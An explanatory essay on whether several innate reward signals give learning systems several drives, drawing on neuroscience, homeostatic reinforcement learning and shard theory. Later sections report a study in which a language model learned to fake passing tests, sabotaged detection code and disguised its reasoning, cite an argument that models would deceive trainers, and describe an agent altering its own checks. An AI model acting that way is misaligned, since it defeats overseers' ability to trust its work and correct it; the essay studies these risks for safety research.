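For safety, the worst answers matter more than the average one. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained separate models to improve the worst 10%, 50% or 90% of their answers, and another that takes the desired level of caution as an input. The table gives average scores over the worst 20% and worst 80% of answers, for safety and for how positive a film review was:

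| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| On the worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| On the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable, set to the tested level | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Caution greatly improved the worst safety scores without worsening the broader average. For reviews, it involved a trade-off, but results varied so much between training runs that the size of the trade-off is uncertain. Merely telling an untrained model how cautious to be worked badly, with a score of 0.98 on the worst 20% for safety.

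These figures come from a model with only 70 million parameters, and the program that scored its safety in the test also supplied the training signal. A separate language model used as a judge gave broadly similar rankings, but no people rated the answers. The adjustable model also learns only where the bad tail begins at each level of caution, which is all CVaR requires, rather than the full distribution.

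## Would several innate signals give a learning system several drives?

In animals, the genome sets many of the rewards that a designer would choose for an artificial agent. An innate steering signal is a reward or other training signal that the genome, or a designer, fixes in advance. A learned drive is a lasting tendency, acquired through such signals, to pursue something. People pursue many things, such as food, friendship and freedom, possibly because evolution gave them many steering signals.

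Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, proposed that the brain learns by reducing cost functions (measures of error), and that these functions differ between brain regions and change as the animal develops. Marblestone still held this view in December 2025, when he told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that machine learning favours mathematically simple cost functions, such as predicting the next word, whereas evolution may have built many specific ones and switched them on at different ages.

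### A learner and its teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a more detailed proposal, which Marblestone supports in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and initially produces nothing useful. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the training signals. On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other largely because their similar learning parts receive different training signals.

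The genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent spiders, so Byrnes needs a way to connect innate signals to learned concepts. He suggests that the learning part contains hundreds or thousands of predictors, each trained to predict one reaction of the steering part. Suppose something small and dark skitters towards a child, and an innate circuit makes her flinch. The predictor for flinching then strengthens its inputs from neurons that were active just before, including those that represent spiders. If she later hears that there is a spider on her back, the neurons that represent spiders become active again, and the predictor signals an upcoming flinch even though she hasn't seen the spider.

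The evidence for this picture is suggestive at best. Asterisk cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That is consistent with a complicated innate teaching system, but those regions also control reflexes and regulate the body, which alone could require many cell types. Marblestone also points to the fruit fly's roughly 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, though 20 is far fewer than thousands. He acknowledges that Byrnes's proposal is not fully worked out, either biologically or as an algorithm.

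In an early essay, *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, Byrnes distinguished three kinds of dopamine signal and compared them to ways of marking an exam:

| Signal | On a marked exam | Proposed example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reward | One grade for the whole exam | Food, pain or social approval |
| Local reward | A grade for each section | How well a bird sang a note |
| Supervised error | The correct answers | The animal should have flinched a moment ago |

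Byrnes has since warned that the essay contains important errors, especially in its anatomy, but he mostly stands by its arguments for why several signals would be useful. The third kind of signal also needn't be dopamine. In *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies*, he notes that the cerebellum gets its corrections through nerve fibres called climbing fibres.

### From several signals to several drives

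The argument that plural signals produce plural drives has four steps:

1. The genome or a designer fixes several steering signals.
2. Each signal strengthens whatever the learner did or thought shortly before it.
3. The signals have different causes, so the learner acquires a separate tendency to seek each cause.
4. These tendencies persist when the signals are absent, and compete to control behaviour.

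The second step fails if the signals are added together before they reach the learner, because the learner then receives one number and arguably acquires one drive with several sources. Suppose its reward is the food it gets plus twice the company it gets. One unit of company then always makes up for two units of food, so with enough company available, the learner would stop eating.

Byrnes thinks that the brain combines its signals into a single overall judgement, for much the same reason as in the common-currency argument. But he points out that an agent that maximizes a sum won't necessarily give up all of one thing to get more of another. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between eating and gaining status, and its reward is the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours spent on each. Five hours of each gives 1.61 + 1.61 = 3.22, while nine hours of one and one of the other gives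 2.20 + 0 = 2.20. Spending no time on one of them would give a reward of minus infinity. The agent therefore divides its time as if it had two drives, even though it has a single reward.

So the objection applies to a sum with fixed weights, but not to every way of combining the signals into a single number. It also doesn't apply if the signals train different parts of the learner, if their weights change with the state of the body, or if they arrive in different situations.

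### Signals for different parts

In an example from Byrnes, an animal spots a lion hidden in the grass. The part of its brain that plans actions should receive a negative error signal because the animal is in danger, while the part that directs attention should receive a positive one so that it does the same next time. If both parts received the sum of the two errors, the errors would cancel. Byrnes conjectures that this is why dopamine rises in the tail of the striatum, which gets input from visual areas, after unpleasant events. However, the tail's responses to threats and actions have other explanations.

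Birdsong provides better evidence. In recordings Byrnes cites, fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in a songbird's ventral tegmental area projected to the vocal motor system, and those were the ones that signalled errors in the song. Most of the neurons that projected to other motor areas signalled nothing about singing. Asterisk adds that the error signals disappear when the bird sings to a mate, so they depend on the situation as well as on where the neurons project.

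However, a separate training signal doesn't necessarily create a separate drive. The song signal makes the bird sing more accurately, but something else may determine whether it wants to sing. Similarly, a predictor that learns when to flinch has acquired a skill rather than a desire to flinch. In Byrnes's model, a prediction affects what an animal pursues only when the steering part uses it to rate a thought as good or bad. The hundreds of signals in his model could therefore produce far fewer drives.

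### Needs as distances from a set point

The body's needs can change what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat outcomes as rewarding when they satisfy physiological needs. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* explains their model as a space with one dimension for each quantity that the body regulates, such as water or glucose. The animal's current state and its ideal state, the set point, are both points in this space. The animal's drive, D, is the distance between them, and an outcome's reward is how much it reduces that distance.

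Suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and 3 units short of water. With ordinary straight-line distance, its drive is √(4² + 3²) = 5. Here is what one unit of food or water is worth to it, and what a unit of food is worth once it has eaten enough:

| Shortage of food and water | It consumes | New distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 1 food | 4.24 | +0.76 |
| 4 and 3 | 1 water | 4.47 | +0.53 |
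| 0 and 3 | 1 food | 3.16 | −0.16 |

The same food is most attractive when the animal is hungriest and becomes a punishment when the animal is full. The reward is still one number, but fixed weights on food and water could not produce this pattern.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking such rewards amounts to keeping the body stable. Discounting is what makes this work. If each reward is the latest drop in D, the discounted total is

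D(0) − (1 − γ)[D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) + …]

The starting distance D(0) is fixed, so the animal gets the most reward by keeping all later distances small. Without discounting, the drops in distance would add up to the starting distance minus the final one, and a long famine would not reduce the total reward if the animal recovered by the end.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine and salt. Salt is also hard for the theory to explain, because the salt-deprived rats described earlier approached the salt lever at once. A learner that stored only past rewards would have stayed away, even if its inputs included its level of deprivation, because it had never been rewarded in that state. In Byrnes's explanation, a predictor signals that the rat is about to taste salt, and the steering part, which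 detects the shortage, overrides the bad value the rat had learned. Like Reward Bases, this explanation needs a separate prediction for salt.

### One learner for each need

In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, Zack Dulberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether it helps to keep needs separate during learning. Their simulated agents moved around a grid in which different places supplied different resources, and had to keep several internal quantities near their set points. One kind of agent had a single network that learned from one reward combining all its needs. The other had a separate network for each need, each learning from its own reward, and chose actions by adding up the networks' estimates.

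The agents with separate learners kept their needs in better balance and coped better when the environment changed, and their advantage grew with the number of needs. They also explored without the random actions that designers usually have to add, because pursuing one need gave the other learners new experience. When a thirsty agent goes to get water, for example, the food learner gets experience of places the agent would not have visited in search of food.

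The networks in this experiment used Q-learning, so they could overestimate in the same way as the two learners at the fork. Perhaps this did little harm because an agent in the grid could fetch food and then water. If taking one resource destroyed the other, the single learner might do better.

These results are good evidence that separate signals can help an agent meet several needs, but weaker evidence that they give it several drives. Both kinds of agent had the same needs, and the researchers judged them by the same overall measure, so the single learner could have the same drives and just be worse at satisfying them.

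### Several drives from one reward

Alex Turner denies that an agent needs several rewards to acquire several drives. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that people wrongly picture reward as something a trained agent must want. In a basic learning algorithm, reward only determines how training changes the network. After an action a in situation s, each connection changes by

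α × R × (the effect of that connection on ln π(a|s))

where α is the learning rate, R is the reward and π(a|s) is the probability of the action. R sets the size and sign of the change, but its pattern across the network depends on what the network was doing. The network may never represent R at all.

Suppose a robot receives the same reward of 1 for picking up litter in a park and for greeting visitors in a lobby. The two settings activate different parts of its network, so the same reward strengthens different connections. The robot can end up with two habits, each triggered by a different setting. Early dopamine models relied on the same principle to get specific learning from a shared error signal.

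Turner and Quintin Pope built this idea into shard theory. A shard is a set of learned influences on decisions. Past rewards strengthen these influences, and certain situations activate them. On their account, a baby who is rewarded for drinking juice first learns to grab juice it can see, and later learns to plan how to get it. They see human values as many such shards, which compete and bargain. Like Byrnes, they assume that a largely untrained cortex learns from innate rewards, but their theory doesn't require those rewards to reach the cortex as separate signals.

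Turner and colleagues later studied a network that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by changing those channels. This shows that one reward can produce several goals that depend on context. But this happened here because the training never separated the cheese from the corner. If the cheese had been placed all over the maze from the start, the second goal might never have developed.

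Shard theory is a worse fit for agents that plan. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns to predict reward and value, then searches for moves that lead to high predictions. Its target is therefore reward, or its estimate of reward. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a capable model that understood its own training would learn to do whatever earned reward, including deceiving its trainers when they would not notice. Byrnes disagrees with the idea of several value systems for another reason. He thinks the steering part keeps judging each thought as it occurs, so an old habit survives only as long as its thoughts still seem good. The rats that approached the salt lever support his view, since they had never been rewarded for doing so.

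The answer may depend partly on the agent's age. An agent could begin with separate habits and gradually bring them under one plan as it learned to predict their consequences. Researchers could look for this by repeating the maze test at several points during a planning agent's training.

### When one reward teaches too much

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of how learning one bad behavior can lead to others. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early in a way that makes the tests appear to pass. They then trained the model on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, and it learned to cheat, as expected.

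At the same time, it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When it was asked about its goals, its answers disguised its real reasoning about half the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training, using conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working on tasks as an agent. This resembles what shard theory predicts when rewards arrive in different situations. More varied safety training worked better, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. With that message, the model still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. The rewards were the same with and without the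 message, so the rewards alone can't have determined what the model learned.

The study did not compare scalar with vector-valued signals, so it doesn't show whether splitting the reward would have limited misbehavior on other tasks. To test this, researchers could train two copies of one model on identical scores for correctness and honesty. One copy would receive the sum of the scores, and the other would receive each score in a separate part of the network. If the second copy cheated as often as the first but misbehaved less on other tasks, splitting the reward would have helped.

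### Would several signals make an agent safer?

With several signals, one could catch errors that another misses. If two automatic graders each miss 10% of bad answers, both will miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same answers. Training makes shared mistakes more likely because it rewards the bad answers that both graders miss.

The way the signals combine also matters. Suppose an honest solution scores 0.8 for the task and 0.9 for honesty, while a dishonest one scores 1.0 and 0.2. If the reward is a sum in which the task counts five times as much as honesty, the dishonest solution gets the higher reward, 5.2 to 4.9. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the honest solution gets the higher reward, 0.8 to 0.2. An honesty signal with too little weight may therefore give almost no protection. Using the lower score prevents a high task score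 from making up for a low honesty score, but an agent can still game whichever score is lower.

A signal's influence may also come to differ from the weight its designer gave it. Byrnes discusses a hunger striker whose desire for freedom outweighs the desire to eat. He traces both desires to innate signals, but thinks the desire for freedom has an advantage because social instincts favour plans that people would be proud for others to see, which can include making it harder to give in. In an artificial agent, a drive that was good at getting the agent to plan ahead could likewise dominate drives with larger rewards, which could be good or bad depending on the drive.

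Byrnes therefore cares more about what the signals reward than how many there are. He notes that some highly capable people seem to lack much of the usual sympathy or guilt, so intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. An agent with separate signals for curiosity, energy and money would have several drives but no reason to care about anyone. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he complains that people think too narrowly about what reward functions can look like. Its companion, *Reward Function Design*, treats human social instincts as apparent proof that some reward functions don't produce ruthless agents, though he admits he doesn't yet have all the answers.

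A point Pope made on AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, gives one reason to copy the brain's signals before fully understanding them. Someone who reproduces the process that made a painting may also reproduce its texture or smell, even without knowing that these mattered. But copying only part of a process can leave out something essential, and nobody has a complete list of the brain's steering signals. Marblestone cautions in Asterisk that even a perfect understanding of these signals might not be enough to steer a superintelligence. He also accepts that if language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, Byrnes's model has little to offer AI safety.

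An agent that understands itself could also remove the checks. Byrnes imagines an agent whose learning part forms a plan to alter its steering part. The predictors summarise the plan, and the innate circuits evaluate only that summary, so they let the plan through if the summary scores well enough. More signals would prevent this only if at least one reliably counted against such plans and the agent couldn't outweigh it with the others.
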